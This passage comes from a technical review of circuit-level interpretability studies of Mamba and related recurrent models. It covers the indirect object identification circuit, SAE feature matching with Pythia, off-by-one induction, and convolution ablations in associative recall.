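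The large effects appeared in the $w_{-1}$ slice, so layer 39's convolution moves each name one position forward before the SSM stores it. This causal test is much stronger evidence than the cosine similarities, which Ensign and Garriga-Alonso warn against relying on.

Patching the recurrent state gave a matching result. When a name is corrupted, the state matters from one token after that name to the end of the prompt. Patching the layer's output instead mattered only at the last token. Layer 39 therefore takes in the names one token late, stores them in its state, and outputs the information needed for the answer at the final position.

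They don't know why the model shifts names. It also shifts other entities, and when a name spans several tokens, the shifted signal is just after the first one. *Towards Universality* (2024) reports a similar shift in a Mamba induction circuit and calls it "off-by-one".

In this particular model, the $w_{-3}$ slice is always zero, probably because of a bug in the training code, so the convolution covers three positions instead of the usual four.

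### Overwriting one name with another

If layer 39 stores names in a simple form, one should be able to replace a name by editing its vector. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso recorded the SSM's input in layer 39, one token after each name, across a large set of prompts. For every name in each of the five name positions they averaged 50 to 100 such vectors. They then tried two edits:

- **Replace.** Substitute the new name's average for the whole vector.
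- **Subtract and add.** Subtract the old name's average and add the new name's, leaving the rest of the vector as it was.

Replacing worked adequately. Subtracting and adding gave the intended new answer a higher logit than the original one more than 95% of the time.

This suggests that names are stored linearly. If each name adds a fixed vector to the activation, then subtracting one name's average and adding another's swaps the names and leaves everything else unchanged. The edit would fail more often if a name's representation depended heavily on context. The evidence is more direct for the SSM's input than for its state, because Mamba also computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and the timestep from that input, so the edit changes them too.

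The researchers also inserted averaged vectors from one position into another. The first three name positions were interchangeable, so a vector averaged from names in third place worked in first place. Layer 39 may not record the order of those names, or it may record the order while other components correct the mismatch.

Vectors from the fourth and fifth positions were much less compatible with those from the first three. The fourth and fifth positions hold the second mentions, so the model seems to use one code for a name's first appearance and another for its repetition. But every name in the second sentence of these prompts is a repeat, so the code could instead depend on which sentence the name is in. Distinguishing these explanations would require a prompt with a new name in the second sentence.

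The convolution in layer 39 is unlikely to create the second code. The third and fifth names both follow "and", and a window of three tokens does not reach back to the full stop between the sentences. The next word differs ("went" or "gave"), but so do the words around the first three names, and those names remained interchangeable. Some earlier layer must therefore have compared tokens and marked the second mentions. Layer 15 is an obvious candidate because it was the only other layer in every minimal set.

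### Searching for the rest of the circuit

To look beyond a single layer, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso adapted edge attribution patching (EAP), which *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced for transformers. It treats the model as a graph, with edges from the embedding and each layer to every later layer and to the final output. With 48 layers, there are 1,225 edges.

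Patching the edge from layer $i$ to layer $j$ changes only layer $i$'s contribution to layer $j$'s input:

$$x_j \leftarrow x_j - o_i + \tilde o_i ,$$

where $o_i$ is layer $i$'s output on the original prompt and $\tilde o_i$ its output on the corrupted one. Doing this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every edge. EAP instead estimates the effect on the score $m$ with a gradient:

$$a_{i \to j} = (\tilde o_i - o_i) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_j} .$$

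The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in each entry of layer $j$'s input. Multiplying it by the actual difference gives the full effect if the score changes linearly between the two prompts, an assumption that *Attribution Patching* describes as the key idea of the approach. One backward pass computes the gradients for all the layers.

The straight-line assumption can fail badly. Suppose the score is $x^2$, and patching moves $x$ from 1 to 0. The true change is −1, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so an estimate made there would be zero. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values. At $x$ = 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, the gradients are 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. Their average is 1, and multiplying it by the change in $x$, which is −1, gives the correct estimate of −1.

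The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Run the model on the original and corrupted prompts and store each layer's output.
2. Run it again with every edge patched at partial strength $\alpha$, and compute the gradient of the score at each layer's input.
3. Multiply each gradient by the corresponding difference in outputs, as in the formula above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for five to ten values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and average the results over these values and over the prompts.
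5. Sort the edges by their scores.
6. Use binary search to find the smallest number of top-ranked edges that gives at least 85% accuracy when all other edges are patched.

Ordinary EAP also adds up each edge's scores over all token positions. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso kept the positions separate, so an edge can belong to the circuit only at the position of a name. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) later explained, using GPT-2 small, that summing over positions can favour an edge with small effects at many positions over one with a large effect at a single position.

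The positional circuit reached 85.2% accuracy and a normalized logit difference of 0.877. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso present it as plots and lists and do not state the total number of edges. The lists contain roughly 530 edges, all of which touch the embedding, layer 0 or layer 39. A 20-token prompt has about 24,500 combinations of edge and position, so the listed edges make up about 2% of the graph.

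The circuit's edges are consistent with a bottleneck at layer 39. Of the 39 layers before it, 34 send it information at all five name positions. Layers 41 to 47 receive nothing at the name positions from the embedding or layer 0. At the last token, layer 39 feeds layers 43, 45, 46 and 47 and the final output. The circuit also includes a few edges from layer 39 at other tokens, but removing them all lowered accuracy only to 83.8% and the normalized logit difference to 0.873. These edges may be mostly spurious, or other parts of the model may compensate for their loss.

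A graph in which nearly every early layer feeds layer 39 explains little, so the researchers used automated circuit discovery (ACDC) to see inside the layers. ACDC is an older and slower method that works backwards from the output and removes each edge whose loss harms performance by less than a set threshold. They started from a version of the EAP circuit without positions and added separate edges for each layer's convolution slices, SSM and gate.

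The pruned circuit scored 88% on held-out prompts, with a normalized logit difference of 0.84. It again contained the convolution's one-position shift in layer 39. Accuracy probably rose because the threshold was so low that ACDC mostly removed edges that hurt performance. This also exposes a weakness in the binary search, which assumes that adding edges never makes a circuit worse.

These scores are not directly comparable to the 87% of the logit difference that the GPT-2 small circuit preserves, because the scales differ. A Mamba score of 0 corresponds to the corrupted logit difference, which is usually negative. If the clean and corrupted logit differences are 3 and −3, a score of 0.84 corresponds to a logit difference of 2.04, or 68% of the clean value. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not repeat Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which had revealed large gaps in the GPT-2 circuit.

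### Compared with GPT-2 small

The two circuits share some operations, but the Mamba account does not explain how the model excludes the repeated names, which is the step that makes the task interesting.

| Role in GPT-2 small | Closest counterpart in mamba-370m |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads record a name at the next position | Layer 39's convolution moves each name one position forward |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated name | Unidentified layers before 39 give second mentions a different code |
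| S-inhibition heads steer copying away from the repeated name | None identified |
| Name-mover heads copy the remaining name at the last token | Layer 39's SSM brings the answer's information to the last token |
| Negative name-mover heads lower the right name's score | Not looked for |
| Backup name-mover heads take over after ablation | Not looked for |

The closest match between the two models is only partial. GPT-2 small uses the shifted name only in a secondary path through the induction heads. In Mamba, names enter layer 39's state through this shift, so the main path depends on it.

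Like the name-mover heads, layer 39 moves information from the names to the last token. Name-mover heads write the name itself, but it is still unclear whether layer 39 writes a finished answer or something that later layers have to decode. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso leave that question to future work.

There is nothing comparable for S-inhibition. Wang and colleagues found that S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about the position where it first appeared, and that the position signal has the greater effect. Mamba may do this differently, because the first three name positions in layer 39 were interchangeable. If the layer does not encode position there, it would have to exclude repeated names by their identity. The Mamba researchers tried to visualise how the timestep adds information to the state or removes it, but did not find the result very insightful.

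Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the right answer, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names were duplicated. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not run this simple behavioural test on Mamba. A similar rise in errors would suggest that Mamba also relies on detecting duplicates, whichever components do the detecting.

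Ensign and Garriga-Alonso describe their result as a partial reverse-engineering of the circuit and as initial evidence that circuit methods work on Mamba. The second claim is well supported, since patching, EAP and ACDC all ran with modest changes and pointed to layer 39. But the methods could transfer even if the circuit doesn't, and evidence of a Mamba counterpart is missing for most of the roles in GPT-2 small's circuit.

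### Later work

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of this study or an IOI circuit for any other recurrent language model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, still uses this study as its example of IOI in a recurrent architecture. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for circuit discovery, treats the IOI circuit as independent of architecture in principle, but its cross-family test covers six transformer families and no recurrent model. The evidence for the layer-39 result therefore comes from one small model and four closely related templates.

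Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, report a bottleneck in layer 20 of Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers. The relative depth is similar, but this is weak support for a common mechanism because they found the layer through a spike in an entropy measure on general text. They also selected 668 of the layer's 768 subspaces as important, so the bottleneck is hardly narrow.

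The closest recent experiment on names, in *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026), used hybrid models. The models read stories in which a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, then were asked where the ball was. To answer, a model has to identify "Alice" and use that name to find "garden". Patching the residual stream at the last token showed that recurrent layers carry the name forward and that an attention layer is mainly responsible for turning it into the answer. Mamba-370m has no attention layers, so a recurrent layer has to retrieve the answer.

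## Matching features and an induction circuit in Mamba and Pythia

Comparing the IOI circuits of GPT-2 small and Mamba required matching their parts by hand. In *Towards Universality*, researchers at Fudan University automated a similar comparison by matching hundreds of thousands of features, which are learned directions in a model's activations, between a Pythia transformer and a Mamba model. They also traced how Mamba performs induction. The "universality" in the title is the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits.

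### Why features and not neurons

Earlier studies compared neurons, the individual entries of an MLP's hidden layer, in networks with the same architecture. Mamba has no separate MLP, so a Pythia neuron has no obvious counterpart in Mamba. The closest candidates are the entries of Mamba's internal vectors after a SiLU. A single neuron also often responds to several unrelated things, so two models could represent the same concepts but spread them differently across their neurons.

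Both models do have a residual stream, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can break either one into features. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a vector $x$ as a sum of a few learned directions:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

The number $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is its direction. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes $\hat x$ towards $x$ and penalises the total activation, so only a few features are active on any one token. The procedure is the same whether attention or a recurrent state produced $x$.

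Researchers can match features between Pythia and Mamba by comparing the tokens on which they are active. If a Pythia feature and a Mamba feature are both active on the phrase "more or less" and almost nowhere else, they probably represent the same thing. Comparing the features' directions wouldn't work, because each model develops its own coordinates for the residual stream.

### The matching experiment

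The main comparison was between Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, and Mamba-130M, which has 24. Both were trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and have a residual stream 768 numbers wide. They use the same tokenizer, so their activations line up token by token. Pythia is larger mostly because it stores separate matrices for reading and predicting tokens, which adds about 30 million parameters.

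The researchers trained one SAE on the residual stream after every layer of each model. Each SAE had 24,576 features, for a total of 294,912 in Pythia and 589,824 in Mamba. They then ran both models on one million tokens from SlimPajama, another text collection, and recorded every feature's activations. For each Pythia feature $i$, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature with the highest Pearson correlation:

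$$\rho_i = \max_j \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(v_i - \mu_i)(w_j - \mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i\, \sigma_j} .$$

Here $v_i$ lists the Pythia feature's activations on the million tokens, $w_j$ lists a Mamba feature's activations, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their means and standard deviations. A correlation of 1 means the two features rise and fall in exact proportion, whatever the scale of their activations. In the paper, $\rho_i$ is called the maximum pairwise Pearson correlation.

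The best of nearly 590,000 candidates will look fairly good even by chance, so the researchers compared the number with baselines. For the lower baseline, they replaced Mamba's SAEs with random SAEs that had the same number of features and the same sparsity. For the upper baseline, they matched Pythia with a second Pythia trained from a different random seed, which changes both the initial weights and the order of the data. They also trained a second set of SAEs on the original Pythia to see how much the SAEs alone vary.

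| What the researchers matched | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia features with a second set of SAEs on the same model | 0.806 |
| Pythia features with a second Pythia | 0.725 |
| Pythia features with Mamba features | 0.681 |
| Pythia features with random SAEs | below 0.2 |
| Pythia neurons with Mamba's post-SiLU activations | 0.291 |
| Neurons, random baseline | 0.078 |

The 2024 preprint of *Towards Universality* used a different text collection, OpenWebText, and reported 0.81, 0.76 and 0.74 for the first three rows. The later figure for neurons, 0.291, is well above the random baseline, so the preprint's description of them as showing almost no sign of similarity is too strong. Still, fewer than 15% of neurons had a correlation above 0.4, while more than 55% of SAE features had one above 0.7.

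Architecture explains only a small part of the shortfall from a perfect match. Retraining the SAEs on the same model lowers the average from 1 to 0.806. Switching to a second Pythia lowers it by another 0.081, and switching from there to Mamba lowers it by only 0.044 more. For over 60% of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba scored within 0.05 of the best match in the second Pythia.

The gap between Mamba and the second Pythia stayed small, between about 0.02 and 0.05, when the researchers varied the sparsity penalty, the number of features, the type of SAE and the text. It was slightly larger, at 0.055, in models with 2.8 billion parameters. The comparison slightly favours Mamba, because its 24 layers provide twice as many candidates as the second Pythia's 12, and a maximum over more candidates tends to be higher.

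Matching features also tend to occur at the same relative depth. The best match for a feature in Pythia's layer $l$ is most often near layer $2l$ in Mamba. The "more or less" feature, for example, is in layer 6 of Pythia and layer 12 of Mamba. Since one Mamba block fills the roles of both an attention layer and an MLP, we would expect roughly two Mamba blocks per Pythia layer if both models build up their features in the same order.

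An appendix repeats the matching with RWKV-169M, an RWKV-4 model several versions older than RWKV-7. Pythia's features had an average best correlation of 0.61 with RWKV's, compared with 0.68 for Mamba. From RWKV to Pythia, the average was 0.49. The researchers say the lower figures could be due to how well the SAEs trained, and they do not claim that Mamba resembles a transformer more than RWKV does. The RWKV result supports the general finding, but less strongly.

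### What a high correlation measures

When the researchers reversed the main comparison and looked for each Mamba feature's best match in Pythia, the average was 0.74, higher than the 0.725 between two Pythia models. This probably doesn't mean that Mamba is more like Pythia than another Pythia model is. The researchers attribute the higher average to Mamba's larger share of layers with simple features, which match easily. Mamba's first five layers mostly match Pythia's first two.

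So the average depends partly on how simple the features are. Pairs with a correlation close to 1 are mostly active on a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Pairs of more complex features usually have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, even when both features seem to be about the same thing. One Pythia feature is active on particular kinds of intellectual works, such as letters and treatises. Its best match in Mamba is active on long words related to books, videos and events, and their correlation is below 0.4.

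For example, suppose that two features are active on the same two tokens out of ten. The first has activations of 4 and 1 there, and the second has 1 and 4. Their correlation is only 0.38, even though they are active on the same tokens. Features for a single token have less room to differ in this way.

To check the pattern more widely, the researchers had GPT-4o rate each feature's complexity from the ten text samples that activated it most. Simpler features had better matches in both Mamba and the second Pythia. The ratings are rough. On the 64 features that human experts also rated, GPT-4o's scores explained only 29% of the variation in the experts' scores.

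The link with complexity weakens the main result, partly because a low correlation does not show that a feature is missing from the other model. The researchers could not identify any feature specific to one architecture. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 were uninterpretable and may be noise from training.

Second, matches between single-token features are weak evidence of what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with randomised weights. The SAEs still found features that responded to one token or a few, but the features did not become more complex from early to late layers, as they do in trained models. Two untrained networks that read the same tokens might therefore have many matching single-token features. The random baseline in *Towards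 Universality* does not rule this out, because it randomises the SAE and not the language model. SAEs trained on a Mamba with random weights would be a better control.

The SAEs are another source of uncertainty. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed that set their initial weights. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder vectors and the two decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features on an MLP in Pythia-160M and 30% on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was larger. Many of the unshared features were interpretable, so any single SAE probably misses some real ones.

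These percentages come from TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of active features per token. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, the type used in most of the Pythia–Mamba comparison, are more stable. The Fudan group's results are consistent with this, since the average between two sets of SAEs on the same Pythia fell from 0.806 to 0.726 with TopK. The comparison is usable only because the second set of SAEs shows how much mismatch to expect when the language model has not changed.

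The matching results are good evidence that Pythia and Mamba represent many of the same features, particularly simple ones, at similar depths. They can't show that the two models compute those features in the same way, because that requires tracing a circuit.

### Tracing induction through Mamba

The Fudan group chose induction (after A B ... A, the model should predict B) and did not use the SAE features here. Instead they applied path patching to Mamba's own components, on randomly generated sequences in which the two A's were 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 tokens apart. They worked backwards from the answer in three steps:

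1. **Find the layer.** They replaced B with another token in a corrupted prompt, and patched each layer's recurrent state just before the second A. They let the change affect the output by any route except through other layers' states.
2. **Find the position.** In the layer that mattered most, they patched the input to the SSM at one token position at a time.
3. **Find the source.** They went one step further back and patched the short convolution's inputs one position at a time, using prompts with a different B or a different first A.

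Patching the state of layer 17 (the eighteenth of 24) had the largest effect at every distance, lowering B's logit by 8.1 to 10.2. Patching layer 20 lowered it by 0.7 to 2.0. Patching layer 12 lowered it by about 2 at the two longest distances, so that layer may help when the repeated tokens are far apart, although the paper treats all layers other than 17 and 20 as mostly irrelevant.

| Patched in layer 17 | Position | Change in B's logit |
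|---|---|---|
| SSM input, different B | B itself | almost none |
| SSM input, different B | one token after B | −9.1 to −16.8 |
| SSM input, different B | two or three tokens after B | −0.3 to +0.5 |
| Convolution input, different B | B itself | −9.1 to −15.2 |
| Convolution input, different A | first A | −8.3 to −11.4 |
| Convolution input, different A | B itself | −1.5 to +0.7 |

Together, the patches trace a fairly complete route from the first appearance of A and B to the prediction of B. At the token after B, the convolution combines B, one position back, and A, two positions back, in a single vector. The SSM writes this vector into its recurrent state and carries it forward. When A appears again, the layer uses the state to raise the score of B.

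A transformer's induction circuit needs two layers, but Mamba can perform induction in one because the convolution comes before the SSM in the same block. The last row of the table supports this. If an earlier layer had already copied A into the residual stream at B, as a previous-token head does, patching layer 17's input at B should have had a large effect when A changed. The effect was small, so most of the pairing of A with B seems to happen inside layer 17.

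The patches show causally which layer, positions and inputs the prediction depends on, but they show less about how the state picks out the right pair when the second A arrives. *Towards Universality* describes the state as storing A as a key and B as its value, but no experiment separates the two or tests how the model uses the second A to query them. Some indirect evidence for a lookup is that changing the first A lowered B's score about as much as changing B did, which would be unexpected if the layer merely favoured tokens it had seen before.

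The paper also claims that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not quantify the similarity. They compared the outline of the transformer circuit from earlier work with what they had found in Mamba. Both circuits link a token to the one before it and later use that link to predict the next token. The circuits are alike at this level of description, but they use different components and store the pair at different positions.

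### The off-by-one habit

Mamba's convolution combines A and B one step later than it needs to. Its window already covers both tokens when it processes B, so the SSM could store the pair then. A transformer's induction circuit keeps its information about the pair at B. Mamba stores the pair at the next token, even though that token is random in these sequences and unrelated to A or B. The researchers call this behavior "off-by-one".

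They found the same one-token shift in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. They patched the SSM's input at every layer and position of the same Mamba-130M, using a prompt about Brandon and Mark, and the effects always appeared at the token just after a name. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had independently found such a shift in layer 39 of the larger mamba-370m. The shift is unlikely to be a quirk of one experiment, since two research groups found it across two tasks and two model sizes. However, both models belong to the original Mamba family and were trained on the Pile.

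Neither group knows why the delay occurs. The need to pair tokens does not explain it. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, found that a simplified single-layer Mamba fails at associative recall (looking up a value by its key) without the convolution. But in their circuit, the layer stores each pair at the value token itself, with no extra delay.

Whatever its cause, this behavior matters when applying transformer methods to Mamba. Patching layer 17's SSM input at B, the position a transformer's induction head would attend to, changed B's logit by no more than 0.01. A researcher who checked only that position would wrongly conclude that the layer plays no part in induction.

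## Associative recall in small models trained from scratch

The experiments on pretrained Mamba models in the last two sections could identify only which parts those models used. By training small models from scratch, researchers can test whether a model still learns the task when a part is removed before training. They can also compare many architectures on the same data.

### Mamba's original induction test

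Gu and Dao ran an early version of such a test in the paper that introduced Mamba. They trained two-layer models to complete a repeated pair of tokens in random sequences of 256 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 16. They tested the models on sequences of 64 to 1,048,576 tokens. Mamba, with 74,000 parameters, was perfect at every length. The best of three transformers scored 99.6% at 512 tokens, 67.6% at 1,024 and 7.0% at 4,096, which is close to the 6.25% expected from guessing.

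Gu and Dao credit the selective SSM, which can store the relevant token and ignore everything after it. But they measured only accuracy, and a recurrent model that has learned to keep its state unchanged can succeed at almost any length, however it paired the tokens. The transformers' failures are also hard to interpret. All three transformers were perfect at the training length, and their scores beyond it depended heavily on how they encoded position, so they may have had a working induction circuit that broke on unfamiliar positions.

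### Reading a mechanism from where the answer returns

In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) studied the models' internal mechanisms. Their main task is associative recall, in which a model reads key-value pairs and must then give the value of a queried key. In their example, the pairs are "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", the query is "C" and the answer is "3".

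The researchers test a two-layer model with activation patching. They corrupt the string by replacing the first "C" with another key, such as "H". The string no longer pairs "C" with "3", so the probability of "3" drops sharply. They then restore the residual stream between the two layers to its original value, one position at a time.

The strings differ only in that one key, so restoring a position helps only if it holds information about the key that the second layer uses. The position where restoring brings back the answer therefore shows how much of the recall the first layer has done.

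| Position restored | What it means if the answer returns |
|---|---|
| Key (the first "C") | The first layer has moved nothing useful, and the second layer does the whole lookup |
| Value ("3") | The first layer has tied "C" to "3" at the value, and the second layer looks up that tie |
| Query (the last "C") | The first layer has already brought the answer to the query |

Arora and colleagues call the middle case induction, because a transformer's induction circuit works this way. The other two cases are direct retrieval, in which a single layer performs the entire recall.

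### Seven architectures on the same task

Each sequence had 32 key-value pairs. The keys and values came from separate sets that together made up a vocabulary of 8,192. The pairings were random, so a model could not memorise them. The researchers trained each architecture on about 100,000 sequences at widths from 16 to 256 and tuned the learning rate each time.

The experiments also covered five designs besides attention and Mamba. DeltaNet is Gated DeltaNet without the gate. Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention, and BaseConv has only the convolution layers. H3 and Hyena are older models whose weights for mixing distant tokens don't depend on the input. The scores below are the average probability, in per cent, of the right answer at width 256.

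| Architecture | Clean | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | **100.0** | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | **98.5** | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | **90.3** |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | **84.7** |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | **29.9** |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
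| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

In the models that learned the task, restoring one position recovers either nearly everything or nearly nothing. Attention and Based (which reached 98.9% at width 128) use induction, while Mamba and DeltaNet have the answer at the query after one layer. The only exception among these models is Mamba at width 32, where restoring the key position recovers the answer, so the second layer does the lookup.

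The patching results suggest that Mamba needs only one layer. A one-layer Mamba did succeed, with 96.25% accuracy at width 256, compared with 91.25% for two layers. Attention and Based both failed with one layer. This is good support for the patching results because it comes from retraining the models and does not depend on any intervention.

The individual scores are less reliable than the overall pattern. DeltaNet scored 85.3% at width 64, 55.5% at width 128 and 84.8% at width 256. The width-128 model has no obvious reason to do worse than the smaller one, so the dip probably reflects an unlucky training run.

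### The tie inside the layer

Patching between layers can't show how Mamba finds the answer within its first layer. The convolution was a likely mechanism, since Based uses short convolutions to tie keys to values. Arora and colleagues retrained Mamba with convolutions that covered four, three, two or one positions, and with no convolution. Mamba learned the task when the convolution covered at least two positions, but failed when it covered only the current token or was absent.

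The implicit attention matrix suggests why a filter width of two positions is the threshold. The weight of an earlier input in a later output depends only on those two tokens and the ones between them. So without a convolution, the weight that the first layer's SSM gives to "3" can't depend on whether "C" or "H" came just before it. A filter over two positions removes this restriction by bringing the preceding key into the SSM's input at "3".

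The researchers then restored the convolution's output in the corrupted run, one position at a time. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some extent, restoring it at the next key ("F" in the example) brought back the answer. The first layer's convolution in these models had carried the key "C" two positions forward, past its value. The tenth model, of width 32, carried the key to the value itself in the second layer.

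This is the same one-token delay that *Towards Universality* reports in the pretrained Mamba-130M. A filter over two positions can't reach from "F" back to "C", so a small Mamba with that filter presumably has to link "C" and "3" at "3", and it still learns the task. Recall therefore doesn't require the delay, which occurs in models with wider filters.

### Whether to call it induction

Arora and colleagues had first contrasted Mamba's direct retrieval with induction. After this result, they argued that Mamba performs induction too, because it associates a key with a value and later retrieves the association. Both descriptions can be true, since direct retrieval refers to what is visible between the layers and induction to what happens inside one of them.

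Mamba does not have induction heads under the strictest definition. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term for heads that both attend to the token induction would predict and raise its score. Mamba has no attention heads, and most of these models link a key to its value at the position of the next key, so even if the layer were read as a head, it would point to the wrong token.

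But Olsson and colleagues chose this definition partly for convenience, because analysing the weights is much harder in large models. The comparison with Based is a better guide to the algorithm. Based has its convolution in one layer and its linear attention in the next, so the tie appears in the residual stream between them. Mamba has a convolution and an SSM in the same block, so the tie never appears in the residual stream. Much of the difference between the two rows of the table therefore comes from how the designers divided the components among layers.

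The broader definition excludes some solutions to the task, even though every solution has to connect keys with values. For example, it excludes a model that finds the position of the first "C" and then fetches the next token, without ever storing the two together. The convolution results are evidence against Mamba working this way. "Induction" is a fair name for the order of operations, as long as readers don't take it to mean that the same positions or layers are involved.

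Training curves do not show whether transformer circuits carry over to recurrent models either. Olsson and colleagues reported that induction heads in transformers form during a sudden drop in the loss. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) saw a similar drop in one-layer Mamba, which learned recall, but also in one-layer attention, which did not.

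### How necessary the convolution is

Okpekpe and Orvieto also dispute the convolution's importance. In their experiments, a one-layer Mamba scored 99% on a version of the task with several queries per sequence, and 98% without its convolution. They found that Mamba learns recall only within a narrow range of learning rates and scores near zero outside it. A coarse search over learning rates can miss that range and make it seem that a model can't learn the task when it can.

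Arora and colleagues searched over learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.03, so poor tuning does not obviously explain the disagreement. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained for 50 epochs, compared with 16 for Arora and colleagues, and used several queries per sequence, which gives a model more to learn from. They also count a sequence mixer and the MLP after it as one layer, and the MLP might combine information about the key and the value that the SSM delivers separately. They did not trace how the model without a convolution finds its answers.

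The same study found that a convolution can help attention as it helps Mamba. Adding one to the keys or the values raised one-layer attention's accuracy from 2% to 99%, but adding one to the queries left it at 2%. Whether a transformer's induction circuit needs two attention layers therefore also depends on which parts each layer contains.

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tested the convolution under tighter control. They switched it on and off in very small models of about 29,000 parameters, each with 1,024 numbers of recurrent state, and averaged over at least ten random seeds (five for the tuned results). With 32 pairs, the results were:

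| Recurrent layer | Without convolution | With convolution | Without convolution, learning rate tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 51.8% | 98.3% | 87.0% |
| Mamba-2 | 15.1% | 59.2% | 17.2% |

Tuning restored most of Gated DeltaNet's recall, as Okpekpe and Orvieto would predict, but did almost nothing for Mamba-2, which gives the other side of the dispute some support. However, Boesch and Wee tried only three learning rates, so they could have missed a narrow range that works. They also used a simplified implementation of Mamba-2, and the official one scored 86.7% with the same amount of state.

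The evidence so far suggests that a convolution makes recall much easier for Mamba to learn, but not that recall is impossible without one. In most experiments, a Mamba-style layer without a convolution failed at recall. Patching inside the layer shows that models with a convolution use it for recall, even if some tuned model can manage without one.

The newest design in the family no longer has this component. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, removed the separate short convolution and changed the recurrence. Writing $z_t = B_t x_t$ for the new input, the update becomes

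$$h_t = \alpha_t h_{t-1} + \gamma_t z_t + \beta_t z_{t-1} .$$

The last term adds the previous token's input again, which amounts to a convolution over two positions inside the SSM. This term and the learned constants added to $B$ and $C$ together made the old convolution unnecessary for language modelling. A 440-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 15.72 without the old convolution and 15.85 with it.

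The two kinds of convolution are not equivalent for recall, though. The new term pairs $B_{t-1}$ with $x_{t-1}$ and never with $x_t$, so it does not store one token's value under the previous token's key. A single Mamba-3 layer should therefore be unable to link the two tokens the way the original Mamba does. Models with many layers could link them across two layers, as transformers do. Lahoti and colleagues did not examine the mechanism, but on one test their 1.5-billion-parameter model found an item hidden in 2,048 tokens of text 95.4% of the time, compared with 53.8% for Mamba-2.

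### When keys and values are not adjacent

In ordinary associative recall, the value always comes right after its key, which suits a short convolution well. Language is rarely this regular. Arora and colleagues give the example "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", where the model has to use the sentence's structure to connect "chicken" with "John".

They built a second task, Associative Treecall, to include this kind of variation. A random grammar generates each string by repeatedly expanding symbols according to rules. The last symbol a rule produces is the parent of the others, and the model has to name the parent of a queried symbol. Suppose one rule produces "p", a phrase and "Z", and another expands the phrase into "s t Y". The string is then "p s t Y Z". The parent of "t" is "Y", one position later, but the parent of "p" is "Z", four positions later, so no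 fixed offset works for both.

The task used 20 symbols and rules that each produced up to five symbols. Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every width, which is surprising given how well its convolution fits the simpler task. The mechanisms were mostly the same as in that task. Attention and Based again tied the key to the value between the layers, BaseConv now did so too, and the other architectures used direct retrieval.

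Removing Mamba's convolution caused the biggest change. At width 256, the model still scored 93.4%, slightly above Based at 92.2%. But restoring the value now recovered most of the answer, so this Mamba used two-layer induction. Its first layer carried the key to the value's position, and its second layer looked up the association. Mamba with a convolution filter one position wide did the same.

An SSM can therefore do what a transformer's previous-token head does, even over varying distances. This makes it more puzzling that a two-layer Mamba without a convolution fails at ordinary recall. It should be able to represent a solution in which a fast-decaying channel in the first layer carries each key one position forward for the second layer to use, so it probably fails because training does not find that solution. This would fit Okpekpe and Orvieto's emphasis on training, although the two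 tasks also differ greatly in vocabulary.

Treecall's grammar makes some pairings more common than others, so a model can get some answers right by memorising them, and even corrupting the key left scores well above zero. In a further experiment, the researchers kept 20% of the possible query-answer pairs out of training. Attention at width 256 scored 95.6% on familiar pairs and 68.1% on new ones. Mamba showed more signs of memorisation than the other architectures, but still generalised better than most of them. Induction did not generalise better than direct retrieval overall, so a transformer-like mechanism is not by itself evidence of a more robust solution.

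### From small models to language models

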